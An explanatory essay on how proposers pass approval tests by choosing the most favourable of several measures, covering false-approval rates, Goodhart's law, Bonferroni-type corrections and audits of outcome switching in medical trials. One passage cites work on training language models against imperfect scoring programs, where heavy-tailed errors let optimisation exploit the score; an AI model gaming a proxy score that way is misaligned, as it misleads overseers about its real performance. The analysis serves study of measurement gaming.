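# Passing a Validation Test by Choosing the Measure: Selection Among Indicators and How a Policymaker Can Guard Against It

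## The proposer, the measures and the pass mark

Selection among indicators is the practice of measuring a proposal in several ways and presenting the best result. It becomes a problem when approval depends on a test. The proposer wants approval for something, such as a drug or a teaching method. The policymaker cannot directly observe whether the proposal is good, and so approves it if a statistic computed from the evidence exceeds a pass mark. If the policymaker chose the pass mark for a single measure, but the proposer had many to pick from, worthless proposals will pass more often than the policymaker intended. Economists often call the proposer an agent or a sender, and the policymaker a principal or a receiver. In drug regulation the proposer is the sponsor.

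### A tutoring programme with no effect

Suppose a firm wants the education ministry to pay for its tutoring programme in every school. The programme has no effect on pupils, but the ministry doesn't know this and the firm may not either. The firm runs a trial, randomly assigning 200 pupils to receive tutoring and another 200 to go without, and records ten outcomes for every pupil. For each outcome it computes a z-statistic, which is the difference between the two groups divided by the standard error (the typical size of the difference that chance alone would produce). The ministry approves the programme if the outcome the firm presents has a z-statistic above 1.645. The results might look like this, with the signs set so that positive values favour the programme.

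| Outcome | z-statistic | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Reading test | 0.31 | 0.378 |
| Mathematics test | −0.42 | 0.663 |
| Science test | 0.88 | 0.189 |
| Attendance | 1.83 | 0.034 |
| Homework completed | −1.24 | 0.893 |
| Teachers' ratings of effort | 0.57 | 0.284 |
| Pupils' confidence | 1.12 | 0.131 |
| Exclusions | −0.65 | 0.742 |
| Library loans | −1.51 | 0.934 |
| Promotion to the next year | 0.02 | 0.492 |

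The firm presents attendance. The ministry sees one number, 1.83, and approves.

The programme's merit is its true value to the ministry, which in this case is zero. Each outcome is a measure, something observable that tends to go along with merit but is not the same thing. The ten outcomes form the menu, and k is the number of measures on it. A single outcome can also yield several measures. The FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), the US drug regulator's guidance to companies, extends the same reasoning to several doses, time points or groups of patients. A firm that recorded only attendance but reported it separately for each of ten year groups would also have a menu of ten.

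The pass mark is 1.645, the value that the z-statistic must exceed. If the programme has no effect (the null hypothesis), the z-statistic for any one outcome follows the standard normal curve, and 5% of the area under that curve lies above 1.645. This 5% is the level of the test, the probability that a proposal without merit passes on one measure that the proposer fixed in advance. Such a pass is a false approval, which statisticians call a Type I error. The ministry is laxer than a drug regulator would be. According to the FDA, the usual level for a one-sided test (one that looks only for benefit) is 2.5%, which corresponds to a pass mark of about 1.96.

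The chance of a false approval would be 5% if the firm had committed to attendance before the trial. Because it instead picked whichever of the ten measures came out highest, that chance can be several times larger.

Power is the probability that a proposal with a given merit passes. If the tutoring's true effect on attendance were 2.5 standard errors, the z-statistic would vary around 2.5 and exceed the pass mark about 80% of the time. With a true effect of one standard error, it would do so only about 26% of the time. Enrolling more pupils raises power because it shrinks the standard error without changing the true effect. A failed test does not establish that a programme is useless, because the trial may have been too small to have much power.

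The last column of the table gives p-values. *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016) defines a p-value as the probability, under a specified statistical model, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. For attendance, this means that if the programme had no effect, a z-statistic of 1.83 or more would turn up 3.4% of the time. The statement expressly rejects reading such a figure as the chance that the programme is useless. The 3.4% also loses its meaning once the firm has picked attendance for its result. The statement warns that a choice of this kind severely compromises interpretation if the reader does not know of the choice and its basis. The same problem arises if the firm looks at bar charts of ten measures and runs a test only on the most promising one.

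### The model

One line describes the situation:

measure i = merit + measure bias i + sampling noise i, for i = 1, …, k,

or in symbols Xᵢ = θ + bᵢ + eᵢ. The proposer sees all k results and presents the largest.

Sampling noise is the error that comes from having tested these particular pupils. Quadrupling the number of pupils halves it. Measure bias is a lasting gap between what a measure records and merit. For example, teachers who know which pupils had tutoring may rate them generously, and enrolling more pupils will not change that.

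More data reduces random error but not bias. Suppose the firm expresses each outcome in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely pupils differ. With 200 pupils in each group, the standard error is 0.1 and the pass mark is a gain of about 0.16. If the teachers' ratings carry a bias of 0.05, a useless programme passes on that measure 13% of the time instead of 5%. With 20,000 pupils in each group, the standard error falls to 0.01. The bias is then five standard errors, and the useless programme passes almost every time.

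For an unbiased measure, the larger trial leaves the 5% unchanged, because the pass mark is set in standard errors. But the larger trial does reduce the overstatement. A z-statistic of 1.83 corresponds to a claimed gain of 0.18 standard deviations in the small trial and only 0.018 in the large one. A large trial therefore gives a ministry some protection, but only if the ministry considers the size of the claimed gain as well as whether it passed.

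Merit, θ, is the same for every measure, so it does not affect which one the proposer chooses. The largest value of θ + bᵢ + eᵢ is θ plus the largest value of bᵢ + eᵢ, so everything the proposer gains by choosing is error. This relies on two simplifications: all measures have the same standard error, so that the largest result also has the largest z-statistic, and merit enters each measure equally. A programme that helped with reading but not attendance would need a separate merit for each outcome, and the proposer's choice might then be evidence of where the programme works. This complication disappears for a programme with no effect at all.

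The noise terms are usually correlated, because the same pupils produce all ten outcomes. If the lottery happens to put abler pupils in the tutored group, reading, mathematics and science all look better. The more correlated the measures are, the less the firm gains by choosing among them, and with ten perfectly correlated measures it would do no better than with one.

The same maximum appears when someone makes repeated attempts at a single measure. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) models a researcher who tries K variants of a method on a benchmark, a standard test of performance, and reports only the best gain. It treats K as growing, because competition rewards more attempts and AI reduces the resources each one needs. The tutoring firm can similarly add an eleventh question to the pupil survey at almost no cost.

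### Goodhart's law

The best-known statement of the wider problem comes from the British economist Charles Goodhart. The Reserve Bank of Australia traces it to one of his papers for a July 1975 conference in Sydney, whose proceedings the bank published. The paper, which reappeared as Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, dealt with the UK authorities' "troublesome and at times unhappy" experience of the new approach to monetary policy they had adopted in 1971. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) quotes the law's original wording: "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". Many people know the law in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's shorter version, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people treat it as a target.

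Goodhart's law seems to have come from an episode in which central banks chose among several measures. An unsigned blog post, *Goodhart's law* (2018), reproduces what reads as Goodhart's own recollection. In the early 1970s central banks adopted targets for the money supply, and each tended to choose the definition of money that had so far tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdowns seemed worst for the definitions the banks had chosen. The account has weak provenance and no figures, and it fits two explanations. Banks and borrowers may have changed their behaviour in response to the target, which is how people usually understand the law. Or the chosen definitions may have looked best partly by luck, in which case we would expect them to deteriorate most even if nobody changed their behaviour. Luck alone would bring a chosen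 definition back towards the others, but would not make it worse than they were.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separated the mechanisms that the law runs together. Their regulator cannot see the true goal G, sees only a metric M, and permits anything for which M is at least some threshold c. This is the ministry's rule in other letters. They distinguish four ways in which it can fail:

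- **Regressional:** the metric equals the goal plus noise, so whatever clears a high threshold tends to have a large noise term as well as a large G. No inexact metric escapes this.
- **Extremal:** very high values of the metric arise in unusual conditions, where the old relationship between metric and goal no longer holds. A wind gauge may read too low in winds beyond its design limits.
- **Causal:** the regulator's own action changes the relationship, as when a dense cluster of windmills alters the wind that the regulator had measured in order to place them.
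- **Adversarial:** another party with different goals exploits the regulator's use of the metric.

The tutoring case is both regressional, because choosing the highest measure also selects for that measure's error, and adversarial, because an interested party does the choosing. Manheim and Garrabrant allow for this combination. In one of their routes to adversarial failure, an agent worsens the regressional error that is always present.

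Their regulator, however, applies one metric to many possible states of the world, while the firm applies many measures to one programme. In the regulator's case, a high score still predicts a better result on the goal, though not as good as the score suggests. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, studied a large set of proposals ranked by a measure equal to the goal plus an independent error. They examined whether the measure and the goal remain correlated among the top scorers. If the errors follow a normal curve, the correlation fades as selection narrows, but extremely slowly. If very large errors are common enough, the correlation can turn negative, and picking still higher scorers then makes the outcome worse. They suggest that with such errors, even a measure with an overall correlation of 0.9 with the goal may not justify selecting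 more narrowly than the top 49%. A ministry that ranks a thousand tutoring programmes by one test has this problem. If each firm may choose its own test, the ministry also has the problem of firms selecting favourable measures.

### Selection, manipulation and fabrication

In the example, the attendance result of 1.83 was correct. An auditor who checked the school registers would find no errors, and would need to see the other nine outcomes to understand what had happened. This choice among true results is selection, which researchers call cherry-picking or p-hacking, and it need not be deliberate. *Screening p-Hackers* (Echenique and He, 2021) distinguishes people who start with a story and discount the evidence against it from people who have no story and search for anything that looks significant. A firm that convinces itself that attendance was always the goal causes the same false approval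 as a firm that searches for any significant result.

Manipulation changes the measured value without changing merit. For example, the firm could telephone the parents of tutored pupils every morning of the trial. Attendance would really rise, but the pupils would learn no more than before. Hennessy and Goodhart model this behaviour. A statistician publishes a formula that gives a characteristic x a positive weight β, and people can shift their x by an amount a at a cost. If the cost is ca²/2, where c reflects how hard the characteristic is to shift, the best shift is a = β/c, the point at which one more unit of shifting costs as much as it gains. Everyone shifts by the same amount, so a statistician who knows c can subtract the effect and predict as accurately as before, but people still incur the cost of manipulation.

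Selection differs on both counts. Searching an existing dataset takes almost no effort, and Echenique and He use this to distinguish their p-hackers from people who put effort into improving a signal. A policymaker who wanted to subtract the expected effect of selection would also have to know how many measures the proposer looked at and how strongly those measures are correlated, and the proposer has little reason to volunteer either.

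Fabrication means reporting data that nobody collected, such as attendance figures that match no register. In the United States, it falls under *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024), a rule from the federal health department (HHS). *Long-Awaited Changes to Research Misconduct Rules Have Arrived*, by Schaefer, Phillips and Folliard, quotes the rule's definition of misconduct, which covers fabrication, falsification and plagiarism but does not name selective presentation. Whether leaving out unfavourable results could count as falsification depends on how the rule defines falsification and on the facts of the case.

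Different fields use these terms differently. Manheim and Garrabrant call a teacher's altering of grades "metric manipulation", but under a misconduct rule the same act would look more like falsification. For the ministry, the practical difference is how each act can be detected. Checking the records can uncover invented figures but not the morning telephone calls, because the registers are accurate. It can uncover selection only if it includes the results that the firm left out.

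### Causes and policies as measures

The menu can contain items other than outcomes. In Echenique and He's model, the outcome is fixed, such as whether a person has a certain disease, and the menu consists of suspected causes, such as genetic variants. A proposed cause passes if it matches the presence or absence of the disease in every one of N people. An irrelevant variant has a (1/2)^N chance of passing, which for 20 people is less than one in a million. But the model's menu is infinite, so even a researcher who knows nothing about the disease can always find variants that match. Merit also differs from the tutoring case because one variant is the true cause and the rest are worthless, so it matters whether the proposer knows something about the disease or is only searching.

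In *The Cherry-Picking Trap* (Ali, Mihm and Siga, 2026), the proposer chooses from a menu of whole policies, called a basket. The proposer knows what each policy would bring to both sides, but the party that must approve the chosen policy may be unable to evaluate it. The model has no sampling noise. The proposer's choice favours the proposer's own benefit, possibly at the approving party's expense. Ali and colleagues assume that the average policy in the basket is good for the approving party, which would therefore accept one drawn at random but may still have good reason to refuse one that the proposer picked.

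## How often a proposal without merit passes

A programme with no effect has a probability a, the level of the test, of passing on any one measure. A firm that can choose among k measures needs only one of them to exceed the pass mark. Suppose first that the measures are independent. Each falls short with probability 1 − a, so all k fall short with probability (1 − a)^k, and the probability of a false approval is

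1 − (1 − a)^k.

With the tutoring firm's ten outcomes and the ministry's 5% level, the chance that a proposal without merit passes is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. The chance is the same whether the firm tests all ten and presents the highest or stops at the first one that passes, because both methods succeed whenever at least one outcome would pass.

| Measures on the menu | Level 5% | Level 2.5% | Level 0.5% |
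|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 23% | 12% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 40% | 22% | 4.9% |
| 20 | 64% | 40% | 9.5% |

As long as k × a is small, the probability that a useless programme passes is close to k × a, so doubling the number of indicators to choose from roughly doubles the false approvals. At the 5% level, a useless programme has a better than even chance of passing when there are 14 indicators.

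Simulation results match the formula. In *Big little lies*, Stefan and Schönbrodt (2023) simulated a researcher choosing among three, five or ten outcomes in data with no true effect, and ran each of many settings 30,000 times. With ten uncorrelated outcomes, the researcher found a "significant" result roughly 40% of the time.

### Correlated measures

The tutoring outcomes are correlated, not independent. To see how much this matters, assume that every pair of z-statistics has the same correlation ρ, and split each one into a shared part and a part of its own:

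Zᵢ = √ρ · M + √(1 − ρ) · Uᵢ,

where M and all the Uᵢ are independent standard normal variables. Each Zᵢ then has variance ρ + (1 − ρ) = 1, and any two have correlation ρ. In the trial, M is the luck of the lottery that put abler pupils in one group, which affects every outcome. U is the luck that affects only attendance, or only reading.

Measure i stays below the pass mark c if Uᵢ is less than (c − √ρ · M)/√(1 − ρ). Once M has taken some value m, the measures are independent, so the probability that all k stay below c is the probability for one of them raised to the power k. Averaging over the possible values of m gives

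P(false approval) = 1 − ∫ φ(m) · Φ((c − √ρ · m)/√(1 − ρ))^k dm.

Here φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ(x) is the area under it below x. If ρ = 0, the shared part disappears and the expression reduces to the formula for independent measures. As ρ approaches 1, it approaches the level a. For most values in between, someone has to compute the integral numerically. With a pass mark of 1.645 the results are:

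| Measures on the menu | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 21% | 17% | 9% |
| 10 | 40% | 34% | 25% | 12% |
| 20 | 64% | 50% | 34% | 14% |

Correlation therefore reduces the gain from choosing but doesn't remove it. Even at a correlation of 0.9, where the ten outcomes are nearly copies of one another, a useless programme passes more than twice as often as the ministry intended. Ulrich and Miller (2020), in *Questionable research practices may have little effect on replicability*, used the same kind of model and also found a pass rate of 34% for ten measures with a correlation of 0.2. They found about the same rate for eight independent experiments, so at that correlation ten measures are equivalent to about eight independent ones. By the same reckoning, ten measures are equivalent to between five and six independent ones at a correlation of 0.5, and between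 two and three at 0.9.

A ministry can estimate these correlations from ordinary school records, without the firm's help, because in a randomised trial of a programme with no effect, the correlation between two z-statistics equals the correlation between the two outcomes among pupils. The correlations will not all be equal, since reading and science scores are probably more closely correlated than library loans and exclusions, so the ministry can run a simulation with the full set of correlations instead of using the integral.

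### Measure bias and larger samples

Stefan and Schönbrodt varied the size of their simulated trials from 30 to 300 people per group and found that larger samples did not make false approvals less common. Sample size does not appear in the formulas above either. Both results depend on the assumption that all the error is sampling noise. If the standard error ignores measure bias, larger samples make false approvals more common, as with the teachers' ratings.

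Suppose the bias of each measure is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation τ. Some measures flatter the programme and others do it an injustice, but on average they are fair. With n observations whose standard deviation is 1, the sampling noise in each measure has a standard deviation of 1/√n. The firm divides each result by 1/√n alone, so for a useless programme the z-statistic is √n × (bias + noise). This has a variance of 1 + nτ² instead of 1, and a single measure passes with probability

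1 − Φ(c/√(1 + nτ²)).

The table uses τ = 0.1. The second column gives the size of tutoring trial with the same standard error. In the trial with 200 pupils per group, the standard error is also 0.1, so measure bias is typically about as large as sampling noise.

| n | Pupils per group | One measure fixed in advance | Best of ten independent measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 50 | 7% | 52% |
| 100 | 200 | 12% | 73% |
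| 1,000 | 2,000 | 31% | 98% |
| 10,000 | 20,000 | 43% | 99.7% |

As n grows, sampling noise disappears, and a measure passes if its bias is upward and fails if it is downward. If the biases are independent and symmetric around zero, each measure has an even chance of passing, and the firm fails only if all k measures fail. The probability of a false approval therefore tends to 1 − 2^(−k), which is 99.9% for ten measures. Correlation between the biases lowers this limit, but it is still 91% for ten measures whose biases are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5.

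Bias also makes it less useful for a ministry to check the size of the claimed gain. Without bias, the best of ten independent measures would overstate a useless programme's effect by 0.15 standard deviations on average in the small trial and 0.015 in the trial with 20,000 pupils per group. With τ = 0.1, the figures are 0.22 and 0.15.

Some large surveys have had lasting bias. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys with official counts of American adults who had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine. By May 2021 a survey of Facebook users, with about 250,000 responses a week, overestimated uptake by 17 percentage points, and its margin of error was too small to see on a chart. A more carefully recruited panel of about 1,000 people was off by 4.2 points. At one stage the Facebook survey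 was no more accurate than a simple random sample of ten people would have been. The official counts also had errors, but the conclusion held when Bradley and colleagues allowed for errors of 5% or 10%.

Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, found a similar pattern in a 60,000-person survey before the 2024 US presidential election. The survey understated Donald Trump's support, and in California and Texas, which had the largest samples, the error exceeded ten standard errors. In Vermont and Wyoming, with fewer than 100 respondents each, it was within the usual two standard errors. The 4,222 Texan respondents gave an estimate about as accurate as one from a random sample of about 19. The states with the most respondents also have the most voters, and Chooi's framework predicts that population size increases the standardised error too, so the comparison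 does not isolate the effect of sample size. Chooi used the raw responses because the survey's final weights were partly based on the election result.

These surveys correspond to the column for a single fixed measure, because nobody in them was choosing among measures. A proposer who could pick the most favorable of several such surveys would do even better.

### Adding measure bias to the standard error

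If the ministry knows τ, it can divide each result by √(1/n + τ²) instead of 1/√n. The z-statistic of a useless programme then has a variance of 1 again, and a measure fixed in advance passes 5% of the time whatever the sample size. This corrects for bias but not for choosing among measures, so the best of ten independent measures passes 40% of the time, as it did before the model included bias.

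It also makes approval harder for good programmes. With 200 pupils per group and τ = 0.1, the measured gain must now exceed 0.23 standard deviations instead of 0.16. A programme with a true gain of 0.25, tested on one fixed measure, passes 55% of the time instead of 73%. Enrolling more pupils lowers the required gain, but never below 0.16, because that much could be bias.

Finding τ is harder, because a bias and a true effect look the same in the data from one trial. Medical researchers estimate it from negative controls, cases where they are confident that the true effect is zero, so anything they measure beyond sampling noise must be bias. In *Interpreting observational studies*, Schuemie, Ryan and colleagues (2013) took three study designs from published research on drug side effects and applied each to dozens of drugs that are not believed to cause the side effect in question. At a nominal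 5% level, the first design gave a significant result for 17 of 34 such drugs, and each of the other two did so for 33 of 46. The first design is close to the symmetric case above, because its average bias was nearly zero but individual biases were large in both directions.

They then fitted a normal distribution to the biases, with mean μ and variance σ², and recalculated each p-value from

z = (estimate − μ)/√(σ² + s²),

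where s is the ordinary standard error. Subtracting μ handles biases that lean one way on average, as they did in the other two designs. After this correction the false alarms fell to 2 of 34, 5 of 46 and 3 of 46. Schuemie and colleagues expected the cost to be a vast increase in the number of real effects missed. The method also relies on the new case having the same kind of bias as the controls, which nobody can check directly.

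For the tutoring programme, a negative control might be the teachers' ratings of each pupil's swimming. Tutoring in school subjects should not affect swimming, so higher ratings for tutored pupils would suggest that the teachers were being generous. The last digit of each pupil's postcode would be useless as a control, because nothing that biases the real measures could affect it. Estimating a distribution of biases takes more than one control. *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) notes that this method needs many more controls than the alternatives and assumes that the biases are normally distributed. However, researchers do not have to show that each control has exactly the same sources of bias as the measure of interest. An education ministry that has funded many trials could collect enough controls, but one judging its first programme would have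 to guess τ.

### Pass marks for a known menu

A ministry that knows the firm had k measures to choose from can set a stricter pass mark. The Bonferroni correction tests each measure at the level a/k. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities, so the probability of a false approval is at most k × a/k = a. This holds however the measures are correlated, provided that the standard errors are right. The Šidák correction instead solves 1 − (1 − x)^k = a for the level x of each measure, which gives

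x = 1 − (1 − a)^(1/k).

For independent measures, the probability of a false approval is then exactly a. The two pass marks are almost the same.

| Measures on the menu | Bonferroni pass mark | Šidák pass mark | Power of one fixed measure (Bonferroni) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.645 | 1.645 | 80% |
| 5 | 2.326 | 2.319 | 57% |
| 10 | 2.576 | 2.568 | 47% |
| 20 | 2.807 | 2.799 | 38% |

The firm's attendance result of 1.83 would fail with a menu of five or more measures. But the stricter pass mark also applies to an honest proposer who recorded only one measure. The last column shows that proposer's chance of approval when the true effect is 2.5 standard errors. If the ministry assumes that everyone had ten measures, this chance falls from 80% to 47%. To get back to 80%, the honest proposer would need about 377 pupils per group instead of 200. The stricter mark hurts a proposer with a good programme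 less if they choose among ten measures, because choosing raises the chance of passing for good programmes as well as useless ones.

Some of this loss of power is unnecessary if the measures are correlated. With ten measures, the Bonferroni pass mark lets through 3.6% of useless programmes at a correlation of 0.5 and 1.5% at 0.9, rather than 5%. A ministry that knew the correlation could use the integral to find the pass mark that gives exactly 5%. At a correlation of 0.5, this would be about 2.45 and the honest proposer's power would be 52%. At 0.9, it would be about 2.08 and the power would be 66%.

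When measures are correlated, the Bonferroni correction can be stricter than necessary. *Bound on FWER for correlated normal distribution* (Das and Bhandari, 2019) proves that with equal correlations and a very large number of tests, the probability of at least one false pass is at most a(1 − ρ), where a is the overall level and ρ is the correlation. This result does not justify relaxing the pass mark for an ordinary menu of measures, because the bound can fail with fewer tests. For ten measures with a correlation of 0.5, the bound would be 2.5%, but the true probability is 3.6%. *Behaviour of FWER in Normal Distributions* (Dey, 2021) shows by simulation that the bound also fails for 100 measures tested at an overall level of 1%. At an overall level of 5%, the simulated probability for 100 measures with a correlation of 0.5 was 2.7%, compared with a bound of 2.5%.

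Correcting for the number of measures available does not fix a standard error that ignores bias. Vaccine monitoring has both problems. Its estimates can be biased, and researchers who check for side effects every month get several chances to see a false alarm, as a firm does when it has several measures. Schuemie, Bu and colleagues (2022), in *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance*, examined nine months of American health records from the 2009 flu pandemic, using 93 outcomes that they did not believe the vaccine could cause. One of their methods compared vaccinated people with patients from the previous year. Without any correction, it raised a false alarm for 28.0% of the outcomes. Correcting only for the repeated checks reduced this to 18.3%, correcting only for bias reduced it to 10.8%, and correcting for both reduced it to 5.4%. Their other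 method, which compared each person's weeks after vaccination with the same person's other weeks, had little bias even before correction, and its false alarm rate stayed close to or below 5% with or without the corrections.

In the tutoring example, the two corrections together make it hard for a good programme to pass. With 200 pupils per group, τ = 0.1 and a Bonferroni correction for ten measures, the measured gain must exceed 0.36 standard deviations. An honest proposer whose programme has a true gain of 0.25 standard deviations passes only 21% of the time, and even an infinitely large trial would raise that to only 47%. To raise it further, the ministry would need measures with less bias.

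All of this assumes that k is fixed and that the ministry knows it. If the firm can add measures until one passes, a stricter pass mark may only lead it to search longer.

### Raising the pass mark when errors have heavy tails

A higher pass mark always reduces the number of useless programmes that pass. It also reduces the number of good ones, so a ministry should care about the average merit of the programmes that pass. Whether that average keeps increasing as the pass mark rises depends on how often very large errors occur.

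Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved two theorems about this in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, a paper on training language models with an imperfect score. Both theorems assume that the measure is the sum of merit V and an independent error X, and that a proposal passes if V + X exceeds a threshold t.

- **Light-tailed error:** suppose the probability of an error above t + 1, divided by the probability of one above t, goes to zero as t increases. Normal errors satisfy this. If merit has a finite mean and no upper limit, the average merit of the proposals that pass grows without bound as t rises.
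- **Heavy-tailed error:** suppose the error is subexponential, which means roughly that when the sum of two independent errors is very large, one of them is almost always responsible for it. Formally, P(X₁ + X₂ > t)/P(X > t) tends to 2. Suppose also that merit has a finite mean and a sufficiently lighter tail than the error, so that t^p × P(V > t)/P(X > t) goes to zero for some p greater than 1. Then the average merit of the proposals that pass falls back to the average of all proposals, as if the ministry had approved them at random.

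A worked example shows how different the two cases are. In it, merit follows a standard normal distribution across proposals, so the average proposal has a merit of zero. The error has a variance of 3 and follows either a normal distribution or a heavy-tailed one (Student's t with three degrees of freedom). The pass mark here applies to the measure itself, not to a z-statistic.

| Pass mark | Average merit of those that pass, normal error | Average merit of those that pass, heavy-tailed error |
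|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 1.19 | 0.77 |
| 8 | 2.11 | 0.38 |
| 20 | 5.05 | 0.15 |

At low pass marks the heavy-tailed measure is the better of the two because most of its errors are small, but it fails at high ones. If the pass mark is 8, a proposal with a merit of 1 needs an error above 7 to pass, and a proposal with a merit of 0 needs an error above 8. With normal errors, an error above 7 is about 14 times as likely as one above 8, so passing is strong evidence of merit. With heavy-tailed errors it is only about 1.5 times as likely, and the ratio gets closer to 1 as the pass mark rises. Almost every proposal that reaches a high pass mark on this measure does so because of one very large error, which a proposal without merit is nearly as likely to have as a good one.

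In the heavy-tailed column, a pass mark of 4 gives a worse result than a pass mark of 2, even though the noise is unrelated to merit and has the same distribution for every proposal. The blog post *Constructing Goodhart* argues that if a measure is the thing you want plus unrelated noise of roughly constant size, you should still push it as high as possible. That is right for normal noise but not for the heavy-tailed noise here.

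Choosing among measures does not turn light-tailed errors into heavy-tailed ones, or the reverse. At high pass marks, the probability that the largest of k independent errors exceeds the mark is about k times the probability for one error. The largest of ten normal errors, for example, is still light-tailed. When a firm can choose which measure to present, a ministry can therefore expect a stricter pass mark to improve the average programme it approves if all the errors are light-tailed. One measure with heavy-tailed errors would be enough to undo this, because at high pass marks the firm would usually end up presenting that measure.

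In a trial with hundreds of pupils and test scores between 0 and 100, sampling noise is close to normal. Very large errors are more likely to come from measure bias, such as a school that records attendance in the wrong units. A ministry could look for such errors in the results of many past proposals. Kwa and colleagues did something similar with two programs that score a language model's answers. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, which they took as a strong sign that the errors were too. Capping extreme values can also make errors lighter-tailed, but it discards information when the real benefits are concentrated in a few extreme cases. In their example, a stock-trading program whose reward is capped would learn to ignore huge gains and losses.

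The assumption of independence is probably the weakest part of the theorems, and Kwa and colleagues say that it seems to fail in practice. In their example, merit is standard normal, and the measure is exact for proposals with a merit above 1 or below −1 but has a normal error with a variance of 4 for the rest. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of merit, but raising the pass mark eventually stops helping. Exceptional proposals are so rare that most proposals above a very high pass mark have a merit between −1 and 1 and a large error. Kwa and colleagues say that average merit approaches zero as the pass mark rises. The limit should be 1, because the proposals from this middle range that pass increasingly have a merit close to 1, but the average stops growing in either case.

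Other forms of dependence are worse. El-Mhamdi and Hoang showed that average merit can fall without limit even if the error has a mean of zero and the same variance at every level of merit. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) gives an example in which large errors occur mainly in proposals with little merit, and the highest scorers have the least merit. In that example, a lighter tail makes merit fall faster, the opposite of what the theorems for independent errors suggest. Before relying on a very high pass mark, a ministry therefore needs to know how common large errors are and whether weak programmes are the most likely to have them.

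## Signs that the measure was chosen after the results were seen

The corrections for choosing among measures all need k, the number of measures the firm chose from, and a ministry cannot work that out from the attendance result of 1.83 alone. An honest firm that committed to attendance before the trial and got lucky would have submitted the same number. The most useful evidence of whether the firm chose attendance after seeing the results is usually a document from before the trial that says what it planned to measure.

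### Outcomes that change between the plan and the paper

Medicine has many such documents, because the law in the United States and elsewhere requires researchers to enter a trial in a public register and list the outcomes it will measure. The trial's main conclusion is based on the primary outcome, and the other outcomes are secondary. Anyone can compare the list with the published paper.

Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, did this for all 67 trials published in five leading medical journals over six weeks in late 2015. For each trial they looked for a protocol (the detailed plan) dated before the trial started, and used the register entry if they found none. All five journals were listed as endorsing CONSORT, a reporting guideline that lets researchers change outcomes as long as the paper discloses the change. Goldacre and colleagues therefore counted disclosed changes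 as correct.

The researchers had named 97 primary outcomes in advance. The papers reported 76% of these as primary outcomes and 4% as secondary ones, and omitted the other 20%. At least one primary outcome was missing in 19% of the trials. Of the 818 secondary outcomes, 45% were missing. The papers also contained 365 outcomes, about 5.4 per trial, that were not in the plans and that the researchers did not declare as new. Of the 67 trials, 58 (87%) had at least one undisclosed discrepancy.

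Goldacre and colleagues sent a correction letter about each of these 58 trials, and the journals published 23. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter. *The Lancet* printed 16 of 20, after an average delay of 150 days. The *BMJ* and *Annals of Internal Medicine* together received seven and posted them all online.

Proposers may well give a policymaker the same reasons the editors gave. The *New England Journal*'s editors said they had no space for every outcome, although their 22 trials included 63 undeclared new ones. They also said any interested reader could compare the documents, which took Goldacre and colleagues one to seven hours per trial. *JAMA*'s editors thought inaccuracies in a register were more a matter for the people who run it. The editors of *Annals* wrote that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship", because plans can turn out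 to be wrong. CONSORT already allows for that, since it only asks researchers to disclose the change.

In a companion paper, also titled *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) analysed replies from 20 teams of trial authors. Some argued that readers should trust the researchers' judgement or that the changes did not affect the main result. Two other arguments raise real questions about what counts as selection.

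One team that had compared drugs for high blood pressure said it had fixed its outcomes before unblinding, when no one yet knew which patients had received which drug. Goldacre and colleagues rejected this defence because CONSORT counts changes from the start of the trial. But picking the most favourable measure requires knowing which measures are favourable, so a change before unblinding is not selection in the sense used here. It is hard to verify, though, that a change came before unblinding. This trial had several conflicting lists of outcomes from around the same time, including two versions in one register and a third in the protocol.

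The other argument was about time points. One team had measured symptoms of depression and anxiety repeatedly over two years, and objected when Goldacre and colleagues counted 21 undeclared outcomes. Both sides were partly right. Repeated measurements of the same symptom are probably highly correlated, so they give a useless treatment far fewer extra chances to pass than the count suggests, but still enough to raise the rate of false approvals well above the intended level.

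A changed outcome does not prove that anyone was looking for a better result, and Goldacre and colleagues did not judge motives. A 2015 review they cite found eight studies that had examined the direction of the changes. In half the trials, the changes favoured significant results. The reviewers thought this was probably an underestimate, because they often couldn't see all the outcomes the researchers had measured. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials*, a literature review, describes a 2024 study of stroke trials in which negative findings tended to go with omitted outcomes and positive findings with added ones. We would expect this pattern if researchers were choosing outcomes by their results.

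### More recent audits

Cristea, Naudet and colleagues, in *Prevalence of Prospective Registration and Primary Outcome Discrepancies*, examined a random sample of 130 trials published in 2024, from all specialties. Only 69 were registered before they started or within 30 days of starting, so nearly half the sample had no early register entry to check against. Of those 69, 24 (35%) had substantive differences between the registered and published primary outcomes. Only 37 of the 130 trials had a primary outcome that was registered in time and reported without substantive change.

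In the newest audit, *Assessing selective outcome reporting in sleep disorder trials* (October 2026), Forbes, Lackey and colleagues compared the first and latest versions of the register entries for 54 treatment trials. Researchers had added outcomes in 57% of the trials and removed them in 41%. In 48%, they had changed a primary outcome in a way likely to affect how people interpret the trial. Among the 51 trials with a substantive change, researchers recorded it after they had finished collecting data on the primary outcome in 31 and after publication in 19. They disclosed it in the register or the paper in only five.

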